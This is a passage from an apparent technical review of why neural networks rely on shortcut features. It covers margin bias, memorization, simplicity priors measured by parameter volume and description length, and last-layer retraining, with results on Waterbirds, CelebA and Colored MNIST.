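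Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with B = 10, d = 300 and a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but only about 90% of new majority examples and 30% of new minority ones. This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because with about 100 minority examples the second condition holds only if C₁ is below 0.37, and the approximate formula gives K ≈ 1.35, which favours the core feature. The formula may disagree with the result because it is unreliable with so many examples in so few dimensions, or because training was still far from the maximum-margin solution.

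### Slow convergence and hard examples

Convergence to the maximum-margin solution is very slow. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all datasets, the remaining difference in direction shrinks only like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) separates the effect of this delay from the effect of the maximum-margin solution itself.

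This delay is called a statistical skew. It appears even in the two-number model of bird and background, which has no noise to memorize. The maximum-margin solution in that model ignores the background if there is at least one minority example of each kind. But during training, the background's contribution levels off at ½ log(α/(1 − α)), or about 1.5 for α = 0.95, while the bird's grows only like log t, where t is training time (steps multiplied by learning rate). By our calculation, t must exceed five million before the background's contribution falls to a tenth of the bird's. The classifier gets the minority examples right long before that, so in this model the remaining reliance on the background does harm only if the background signal becomes stronger than it was in training.

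To isolate the delay in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Exact repeats add no new constraints, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained on the repeated data relied more on the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and small photographs.

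The other cause, geometric skew, affects the maximum-margin solution itself. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to features of handwritten digits, larger training sets required larger weights. They suspect, but don't prove, that this is because larger sets contain more unusual examples. Because the minority examples are few, fitting them alone takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the shortcut for the majority and the other features mainly for the minority.

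If r is the size of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all examples, and the shortcut has size 1, then its weight w_s in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

For r = 0.01, the weight on the shortcut is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on the weight falls to zero. Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the shortcut need not cause errors, and they give an example in which test accuracy is 100%. Their theorem is stronger on this point because it compares the shortcut's contribution with the core feature's.

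Geometric skew makes the worked example more realistic. The example represents the bird as a single number that is equally clear in every photograph, but in real photographs some majority-group birds are half hidden or in odd poses. The background makes these images easy to fit, which would be hard using the bird alone.

### Larger models

If the difficulty of memorizing examples counts against the shortcut, anything that makes memorization easier should favour the shortcut. In the worked example, raising d from 200 to 2,000 lowers a from 0.17 to 0.03. Widening a network similarly gives it more ways to tell individual images apart.

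Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested how model size affects worst-group accuracy under reweighting, which scales each group's loss so that all groups count equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. The widest networks fitted every training example, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a frozen network. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations, but at most 57.6% with enough combinations to fit all the training images. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets. Without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

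Giving the minority examples more weight stops working when a model is large enough to fit them all, because its maximum-margin solution is the same whatever the weights on the examples. Repeating some of the examples doesn't change that solution either. A small model cannot memorize the minority examples, so giving them more weight forces it to use a feature that works for them.

Removing majority examples, however, does change what the network learns. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, they kept only 3.4% of the data, yet a large network reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. This supports the memorization explanation, because the smaller dataset contains far fewer majority examples that are hard to fit with the core feature.

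Their theory assumes that the core feature is noisy, so a classifier using it must memorize a fixed fraction of the examples. A classifier using the shortcut must memorize only the minority of examples that the shortcut misclassifies. In their main simulation, the core feature alone can be right at most 84% of the time, while the shortcut matches the label in 90% of the training examples. Some use of the shortcut therefore lowers the loss in ordinary training. Reweighting removes that advantage by balancing the groups, so when large reweighted models still fail, that is better evidence of an inductive bias.

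These results concern the capacity to fit a particular training set, so they do not imply that larger models are worse in general. With DINOv2, the larger model did better on Waterbirds.

### Signs of memorization in trained networks

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, compared training with and without noise in a setting much like Puli and colleagues'. Without noise, the classifier first used the shortcut and then moved to the core feature, but with noise it memorized the minority examples and kept using the shortcut. They also state a theorem to this effect, but its condition on the amount of noise, d much larger than log N, cannot be sufficient. The condition allows a linear classifier to have far fewer weights than training examples. Such a classifier has nearly the same error on its training examples as on new examples from the same source, so it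 cannot memorize a tenth of the data.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect on Colored MNIST, where adding random noise to the images made networks rely more on colour. The noise is unrelated to the label, but it makes each image more distinctive. The noise may also make the digits harder to read, so the experiment does not show that memorization was the cause.

Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's confidence in each Waterbirds training image depended on having that image in the training set. It depended more on this for minority images, as expected if the network memorizes them. They then developed a training method that emphasizes images a network gets wrong when it has not trained on them. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% without any group labels. But another method, which uses such mistakes to guess the groups, also scored 88.1%, so the improvement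 may come from finding the minority examples.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorization in individual channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on a minority group and by at most about 2 points on a majority group. Accuracy on new minority images stayed relatively stable, which suggests that the channels held information about particular training images. But the network correctly classified only 48% and 70% of the training images in the two minority groups, compared with 36% and 57% of new ones. Memorization could explain the gap of about 12 points in each group, but most of the network's errors on new minority images had another cause.

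### Uniform margins

Puli and colleagues argue that maximizing the margin is the wrong bias when the core feature determines the label. A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, while one that relies on a shortcut tends to give majority examples larger margins. They prove that in their linear setting, when there are more examples than weights, only the core-feature classifier has equal margins on all training examples.

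The theorem does not extend to models large enough to memorize freely. In the worked example, the memorizing solution also gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that in large models, more than one solution can have equal margins, so their theorem can't fully explain results with modern networks.

They tested four loss functions that encourage equal margins by no longer rewarding larger margins beyond some point. One, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty λf(x)² on the network's score f(x). Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced it to counter gradient starvation. Another follows the ordinary loss up to a chosen margin, then rises as its mirror image.

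The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, as a range across all four losses. The researchers tuned the training settings using group labels on the validation set for the first two columns of results, and only class labels for the last two.

| | Ordinary loss, group labels | Margin control, group labels | Ordinary loss, class labels | Margin control, class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
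| CelebA | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

All four losses beat the ordinary loss on every dataset, although each figure is an average of only two runs. The improvement without group labels is more informative, because the researchers could not directly select models that did well on the minority groups. But the scores on Waterbirds are well below the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues' network reached when the background carried no information, so margin control seems to remove only part of the reliance on the background.

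Ordinary training can sometimes have a similar effect. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight penalty changed worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best ordinary network came from the 13th pass through the data, when its loss was still about 0.4 in both majority and minority groups. Puli and colleagues suggest that large learning rates and penalties keep the margins from growing. A network at that stage is far from the limit in the maximum-margin theorem, so the theorem describes long training runs better than it describes networks stopped early.

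### Other losses and optimizers

Models trained with squared-error loss can also rely on shortcuts, even though this loss does not push margins towards infinity. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse linear regression in which the target depends only on the core feature and random noise. They measure reliance on the shortcut by replacing the core feature with one from an unrelated example and checking whether the output still correlates with the original target. When there are more examples than weights and no penalty on the weights, the expected reliance is zero.

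A penalty λ‖w‖² can make a model use a shortcut it would otherwise ignore. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut are both ±1 and agree on 95% of examples, and we have unlimited data. Without a penalty, regression gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the sum of squares. The model benefits from the shortcut without memorizing any examples, although it still gets the sign right on the minority examples, where the two features disagree.

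Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough data, the penalty that minimizes held-out loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty means more reliance on the shortcut. Tuning the penalty on ordinary held-out data can therefore increase that reliance. Held-out accuracy reveals the core rule when that rule fits perfectly and the alternative is memorization, but with noisy targets and limited data, some use of the shortcut makes predictions on data from the same source more accurate.

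Very large models can behave as if they had a penalty even when they have none. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a wide model with random nonlinear features and no penalty makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive λ. The nonlinear part gives each training example a direction that it barely shares with other examples, much like the noise in the worked example. The model can use these directions to fit what its linear part doesn't, so the linear part can keep its weights small. In their experiments on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, a two-layer network trained with almost no penalty also relied on the shortcut.

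The preference for larger clusters does not depend on maximizing the margin. It also extends beyond linear networks, since Lim and colleagues found it in a two-layer ReLU network when the clusters were wide.

The choice of optimizer may also affect whether the shortcut persists. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias from gradient descent, though Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam also tends towards maximum-margin solutions. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks trained with Adam show less simplicity bias than those trained with stochastic gradient descent and do better on datasets with spurious correlations. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, computing each step from a smaller batch of examples reduced the reliance on colour. Their theory also predicts that small batches favour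 the core feature and full batches favour the shortcut, but it assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature.

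## Simplicity as a prior: parameter volume and description length

Results about margins and optimizers explain a network's choice of feature by the path training takes through the space of weights. Another explanation starts from the fact that some functions are computed by far more settings of the weights than others. If training picked at random among the settings that fit the data, it would usually end up with a function that many settings compute.

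We can calculate this for the two-number model of bird and background. Suppose the background signal is three times as large as the bird signal, and the two always agree in training. A pair of weights then fits the training data if w_c + 3w_s is positive, and it misclassifies a duck on a lawn if 3w_s is larger than w_c. If we draw both weights from the same bell curve around zero, about 80% of the pairs that fit the data classify by the background and 20% by the bird. With signals of equal size, the split is 50–50. In this model, random sampling favors the larger signal less strongly than gradient descent from zero, which always follows it.

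The share of random weight settings that compute a function is its parameter volume.

### Random weights mostly compute simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured parameter volumes in a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018). Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so we can write each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared again and again, and these were simple. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

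"Simple" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string. A short program can print 128 zeros, but for most strings no program is much shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute this quantity in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on how well a file-compression method shortens the string. Their data agree with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

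P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Under the bound, complex functions must be rare, but simple functions can be rare too. The researchers estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range comes from extending a fitted curve, since 10 billion samples can directly show only about ten orders of magnitude.

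This left open whether the bias was the reason networks do well on new data, because nobody could change it much and measure the effect. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias by drawing the random weights from a wider distribution, in networks whose units apply the tanh function. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the rest. Networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than networks with the weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was complex.

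Even the weakly biased network was about 10^25 times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. That bias was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If P(f), the probability that random weights give the function f, falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to give a function at any level of complexity. If P(f) falls more slowly, random weights mostly give complex functions.

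Widening the distribution of starting weights also changes where training begins, so the training process could have caused the extra errors. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions, using only the random-weight probabilities and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends. On small sets of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks with a weaker bias again made more errors, though these systems were too large for the same calculation.

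When a shortcut and the core rule fit the training data equally well, only their parameter volumes matter. If P(f) falls like 2^(−K), a shortcut with a description 10 bits shorter than the core rule's is about 1,000 times as likely.

### Does training sample the weights evenly?

The argument depends on the assumption that gradient descent picks fitting weights roughly in proportion to their volume. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this assumption in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how accurately a typical weight setting that fits every training image classifies new ones. With 30 training images of digits, a typical setting of their base network was 28.5% accurate, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient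 descent therefore found settings that were more accurate than typical ones, especially when data were scarce, and volume explained more of the result as the training set grew. Nobody knows whether the gap would close with much more data or with continuous weights.

Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a deep network, and proves that most weights that fit the training data generalize well when the network is deep relative to its width, but not when it is wide relative to its depth. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider it unlikely that training real networks samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume, but they defend a looser version in which volume determines which of several separate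 low-loss regions training reaches. They found that overfitted networks occupied smaller volumes.

### Colour before orientation

These studies measured accuracy on ordinary test data, not which of several equally predictive features a network chose. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared such features directly. Each training image showed a single geometric figure from one of three classes, and its colour, shape, scale and orientation each varied with the class, so any one of the four was enough to predict the label. At test time the four varied independently. The predictions of a network that relies only on colour would then match the class indicated by colour on every image, and the class indicated by each other feature on a third of them.

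A fully connected network and a vision transformer behaved almost exactly like that. ResNet20, a small convolutional network, also strongly preferred colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking hardly changed over ten runs with different starting weights. In a similar experiment on photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. None of these three attributes fully explained the networks' answers, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled feature.

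To compare volumes, Scimeca and colleagues first trained a ResNet20 to use one chosen feature. They then shifted its weights by a random amount, retrained it on the tied data, and recorded how large a shift made it stop using that feature. Networks that used colour withstood the largest shifts, followed by those that used shape, scale and orientation. Networks that used the other features tended to switch to colour when shifted far enough. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball with a 1% larger radius has about 20,000 times the volume, so small differences in distance can mean enormous differences in volume. The researchers also traced a path of near-zero loss from a network that used colour to one that used orientation, and the networks along most of it used colour.

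Both measurements are indirect. The shifting experiment includes retraining, so it partly measures where gradient descent tends to go. A single path samples very little of the space.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to the features' complexity, which they estimated as the size of the smallest ResNet20 variant that could fit the labels with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. ResNet20 favoured the features in the same order, except that the shifting experiment put shape ahead of scale. If these networks struggled to fit orientation even when it was the only useful feature, their low reliance on it may be partly a failure to learn it. The preference for colour over scale and shape is therefore cleaner evidence of inductive bias.

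### Learning as compression

Volume alone does not tell us how much better a complex rule must fit before a learner should switch to it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this with the minimum description length principle, which prefers whatever model gives the shortest complete description of the data. Imagine sending the labels of N photographs to someone who already has the photographs. We can send a rule that predicts the labels, then whatever extra bits are needed to correct its predictions. Leaving out the bits that every rule needs because the labels are partly random, the expected cost is

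total cost = L + N × D

where L is the number of bits that describe the model and D is the average number of excess bits per label. A label to which the model gives probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, so a confident mistake is expensive. If a perfect rule exists, a shortcut that is right 97% of the time, and gives its answers that much confidence, has a D of about 0.2.

Minimizing this cost selects the most probable model given the data, if each model's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−L). The compression account therefore keeps the simplicity prior and adds the evidence from data that the shortcut predicts less well.

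Suppose a shortcut costs 100 bits to describe and has 0.2 excess bits per label, while the core rule costs 1,000 bits and has 0.02. A more elaborate rule costs 10,000 bits and has no excess. It uses every cue to the environment, meaning the source an example came from, such as one camera site with its own mix of animals and scenery. The total costs in bits are:

| Training examples | Shortcut | Core rule | Rule that uses every environment cue |
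|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,020 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 20,100 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 450,000 | 90,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 21,000 | 10,000 |

The core rule gives the shortest total description between 5,000 and 450,000 examples. The lower limit is the number of extra bits needed to describe the core rule instead of the shortcut, divided by the bits it saves per label, 900/0.18. The same calculation for the elaborate rule compared with the core rule gives the upper limit, 9,000/0.02. If the shortcut predicted the label as well as the core rule does, the saving would be zero and no amount of data would make the learner switch to the core rule. If the core rule took more than 9,010 bits to describe, it would never give the shortest total description, and the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the elaborate rule.

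The compressor chooses among functions that fit equally well only in the fully tied case. Below 5,000 examples, it selects a shorter model that fits worse. Above 450,000, it stops using the core rule because environment cues add 0.02 bits of information about the label. This is the structural conflict that D'Amour and colleagues describe. More data of the same kind then makes the classifier less suitable for use elsewhere.

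### Measuring the cost of a model

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a trained network, so Marty and colleagues estimate L from how quickly a network learns the feature. The method, prequential coding, sends the labels one at a time. Sender and receiver train identical networks on the labels already sent, and use the current network's predictions to encode the next one. Early predictions are poor, so early labels cost extra bits. By the end, the receiver can train the same final network without any further message, so the extra bits have in effect paid for the model:

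L ≈ Σ_i [ loss on label i when the network has seen only the earlier labels − loss of the final network on label i ]

If a network guesses blindly on the first 100 yes-or-no labels and predicts perfectly from then on, each of those 100 labels adds one bit to L, for a total of 100 bits. For a feature that takes 1,000 examples to learn just as abruptly, L is 1,000 bits. To save computation, Marty and colleagues retrained the network only at a series of growing dataset sizes.

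They tested the theory on a modified Colored MNIST, in which a small fully connected network classified handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. The images came from two environments, with red marking the high digits in one and the low digits in the other. In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while the digit always did. The network relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was large.

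In another experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Each environment had its own 50 patterns, and a column of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of them. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict the label exactly. As the training set grew, the network relied more on the digit at first, then less as it learned the patterns.

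Marty and colleagues varied the noise and the number of patterns, and compared the predicted and observed switching points for each version. They defined the observed point as the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The correlation between predicted and observed points was 0.976. The switch to the digit came earlier when the colour cue was noisier, and the switch away from the digit came later when there were more patterns.

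This is good evidence that the speed at which a network learns each feature on its own predicts which one it will use when they compete. It is weaker evidence that networks minimize description length, because L comes from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The theory also compares rules that each use a separate set of features, whereas the trained networks shifted gradually and used a mixture near the switching point. The experiments cover only one small architecture on simple images, since each estimate of L requires training many networks.

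### Is a shortcut rational when data are scarce?

Marty and colleagues describe memorization as "rational" when there are too few examples to justify the cost of a structured model, and the same reasoning applies to shortcuts. There is a good argument for it. A learner that considers every 1,000-bit rule has 2^1000 options, as many as there are ways to label 1,000 photographs with two classes. Finding one that fits 1,000 labels is therefore weak evidence that it will work on new photographs. A 100-bit rule is very unlikely to fit them all by luck. A standard bound, which Mingard and colleagues also use, makes this precise. If a rule of at most K bits fits m examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new examples is no more than about

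(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 7% when K = 100 but 70% when K = 1,000, which is too high to be useful.

But the bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training set, so it doesn't cover ducks on lawns. A developer who knows that the classifier will be used on such ducks has information that the training set lacks, and would be irrational to ignore it.

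The argument also depends on the language used to measure description length. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because we can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours. They also give a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that for any input outside the training set, the functions that fit the training data divide equally among the possible labels. A preference for colour over shape therefore can't come from the training data alone. In Marty and colleagues' method, the network and its training procedure serve as the language. A network that already recognizes birds needs few examples to learn the bird rule, so the rule has a shorter description for that network than for an untrained one. Marty and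 colleagues suggest this as a reason pretraining helps.

We may even have reason to distrust the simplest rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that engineers have struggled for decades to solve problems such as object recognition, so a trivial solution that seems to work is probably a shortcut. It proposes detecting shortcuts with a very low-capacity network. This prior is sensible for object recognition but would be bad for an easy task, so it too relies on knowledge from outside the data.

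Relying on a less accurate feature can be rational in the compression sense. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks kept using a linear feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored slabs that were always right. If the linear feature was uninformative in a tenth of the examples, which would give 95% accuracy, encoding the labels with it would take 0.1 more bits per label than encoding them with the slabs once the network had learned them. The linear feature would still give a shorter total code if the network had to see more than about a tenth of the training set before it could learn the slabs.

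### Where measures of simplicity disagree

Researchers use "simple" in at least four ways, and the differences affect what counts as an explanation.

| Measure | What it counts | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | Pieces in the simplest boundary that makes the best use of the feature | How the feature is laid out in the input |
| Parameter volume | Share of random weight settings that compute the function | Architecture and distribution of starting weights |
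| Description length | Bits in the shortest description | Description language |
| Ease of learning | Examples or training steps needed | Architecture, optimizer, training data and budget |

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) finds no consensus on how to define simplicity but expects the measures to agree closely in practice, except on specially constructed functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several complexity measures were correlated but not interchangeable.

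Parity can be described briefly but is hard for networks to learn. Paren trained networks on the parity of 8 bits hidden among 16. There are 12,870 ways to choose the 8 bits, so in a language that has a word for parity, specifying the right choice takes less than 14 bits. How hard the function is to learn depends on the training set, even though its description stays the same. In 10,000 training steps, a small Transformer reliably learned it from 8,000 examples that it saw repeatedly, but failed when every batch was new. With a fixed number of training steps, more data can therefore keep a network from learning a complex rule, whereas the compression account predicts that more data favours such rules. When Paren lengthened training in proportion to the data, larger training sets generally helped again.

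Architecture matters too. In Paren's experiments, Transformers did better than fully connected networks on noisy labels but worse on long parities, although the networks also differed in size and training settings. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that Transformers fail to learn many Boolean functions from noisy inputs, and attributes this failure to their preference for simple functions, based on experiments with modified loss functions.

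The measures also respond differently to the size of a signal. Making the background three times stronger leaves the number of linear pieces unchanged and adds at most a few bits to a description. But it makes the background more available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, and raises the parameter volume of the background rule in the two-number model.

Parameter volume, converted into bits by taking its negative logarithm, can also disagree with description length. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random starting weights would match the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, with a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. This is about 1.2 billion bits, while storing the model's 31 million weights as 32-bit numbers takes about 1 billion. Their method tends to underestimate volumes, which would make the 1.2 billion figure too high. The distribution of starting weights may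 also be a poor code for trained networks.

For photographs, as with MNIST-CIFAR, researchers usually judge whether one feature is simpler than another by how easily networks learn it, or by a proxy such as the size of the smallest network that fits the labels.

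## Whether the intended feature is present inside a trained network

A network that labels a duck on a lawn as a "landbird" may have lost all information about the duck, or it may encode the duck but give it too little weight in its last layer. In the second case, a small set of well-chosen photographs may be enough to repair the classifier.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the linear probe into a repair method, which they call deep feature reweighting. Let φ(x) be the activity of the last hidden layer for image x. The network's score is then w·φ(x) + b, and the method replaces only w and b:

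1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set in the ordinary way.
2. Discard w and b, and freeze all the other weights.
3. Take every example of the smallest group in the validation data, and draw equally many at random from each of the other groups.
4. Compute φ(x) for these examples and fit a new w and b by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the resulting weights.
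6. Measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

The table gives their results in percent, for a ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text.

| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

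The repaired Waterbirds classifier still belongs to the function class F, so misspecification can't explain why the score was lower before retraining. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, as we would expect if the spurious features add information about the label.

The classifier could have learned about birds from the balanced examples, and its scores would then be weak evidence about the original network. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training all the layers from scratch on the balanced set. Worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% on Waterbirds, so the bird features must have come from the frozen layers. It was 77.8% on CelebA, where training on the balanced set alone can therefore account for much of the accuracy.

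Retraining the last layer on balanced data, like tuning on it, provides information about which feature people want. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that retraining helps even when the held-out examples are as skewed as the training set. They found no improvement when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, and large improvements when it was better balanced. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that retraining helps because the network has not already fitted the held-out examples. A linear layer with access to both bird and background features will keep using the background if doing so improves its fit to the new data.

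### Birds without backgrounds

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and, without retraining the last layer, tested each network on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
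| 50% of backgrounds match | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% match | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% match | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

When shown birds without a background, the networks trained on skewed data classified them almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. They did this with their original last layers, so their output does depend on the bird. A network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so it misclassifies a duck on a lawn when the lawn contributes more to the score than the duck does.

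Low worst-group accuracy doesn't always mean that a network relies on a shortcut, because unfamiliar backgrounds can also cause errors. The network in the last row had seen only grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned any link between background and label from this dataset, yet it scored just 75.2% on images with natural backgrounds. Unfamiliarity is a less plausible explanation for the other networks' errors, because they had all trained on images with natural backgrounds.

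Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. When bird and background were 95% correlated, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, and it rose to 93.1% when they removed the birds. With a 100% correlation, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. Networks therefore rely on the bird to classify the background about as readily as they rely on the background to classify the bird.

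When bird and background are fully correlated, the training images and labels are the same for both tasks, so the two networks should differ only by chance. In the minority groups, where bird and background disagree, an answer that is wrong about one is right about the other. If a network follows the bird in 38.4% of the images in one minority group, it follows the background in the other 61.6%. The 36.1% for following the background must then come from the other minority group, where the network mostly followed the bird. So this pretrained ResNet-50 had no consistent preference for backgrounds when the two features were fully correlated in training.

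### What ImageNet contributed

All these Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the contributions of ImageNet pretraining and Waterbirds training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after they retrained the last layer on balanced data.

| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
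| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Benchmark only, from random weights | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet, then benchmark | 92.9 | 88.3 |

A network that had never trained on Waterbirds did almost as well as one that had. The 94% on grey backgrounds therefore shows that training on fully skewed data did not erase the bird features, but it is poor evidence that such training creates them. Izmailov and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 88.2%, without training on Waterbirds. They also tested a larger convolutional network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. It reached 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of what features a network learns.

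The network trained from random weights may have done poorly because the background kept it from learning features of the birds, or because 4,795 photographs are too few. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 photographs, a network trained from random weights did learn hair colour, even though hair colour correlates with gender. But gender predicts hair colour only weakly in CelebA, so the shortcut was less likely to displace the intended feature.

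### Starting from random weights

The Dominoes images, which put an easy digit above a harder picture, are a better test because Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet on them from random weights. They then used balanced images to fit a linear probe that identifies the bottom picture from the last hidden layer. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the probe was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the bottom pictures alone. When the digit always matched, the networks' output did not depend on the bottom half. The probe could still identify the bottom picture with high accuracy when it showed a digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck, as in MNIST-CIFAR.

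High decoding accuracy does not prove that the network learned the bottom picture because the picture predicted the label. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so filters learned for the top digit also respond to the bottom picture. To measure this effect, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted a new last layer on complete images. The new layer identified the bottom picture with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles, where guessing gives 50%.

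When the features were fully correlated, only the network trained on pairs of digits clearly beat this baseline, with a decoding accuracy of 99%. For clothing and vehicles, accuracy was about the same as for a network that had never trained on the bottom pictures. So only one of the three datasets provides evidence that networks learn the core feature even when the features are fully correlated. When the correlation was below 100%, decoding beat the baseline on all three datasets.

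In a five-class version of Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer declined gradually as the correlation between colour and label grew stronger. A small convolutional network trained with no such correlation reached 94.5% on its worst group. When colour matched the label in 95% of the training images, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. With a 99.5% match it rose from 0% to 80.4%, and with a 100% match from 0% to 77.3%.

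### Features that training makes harder to decode

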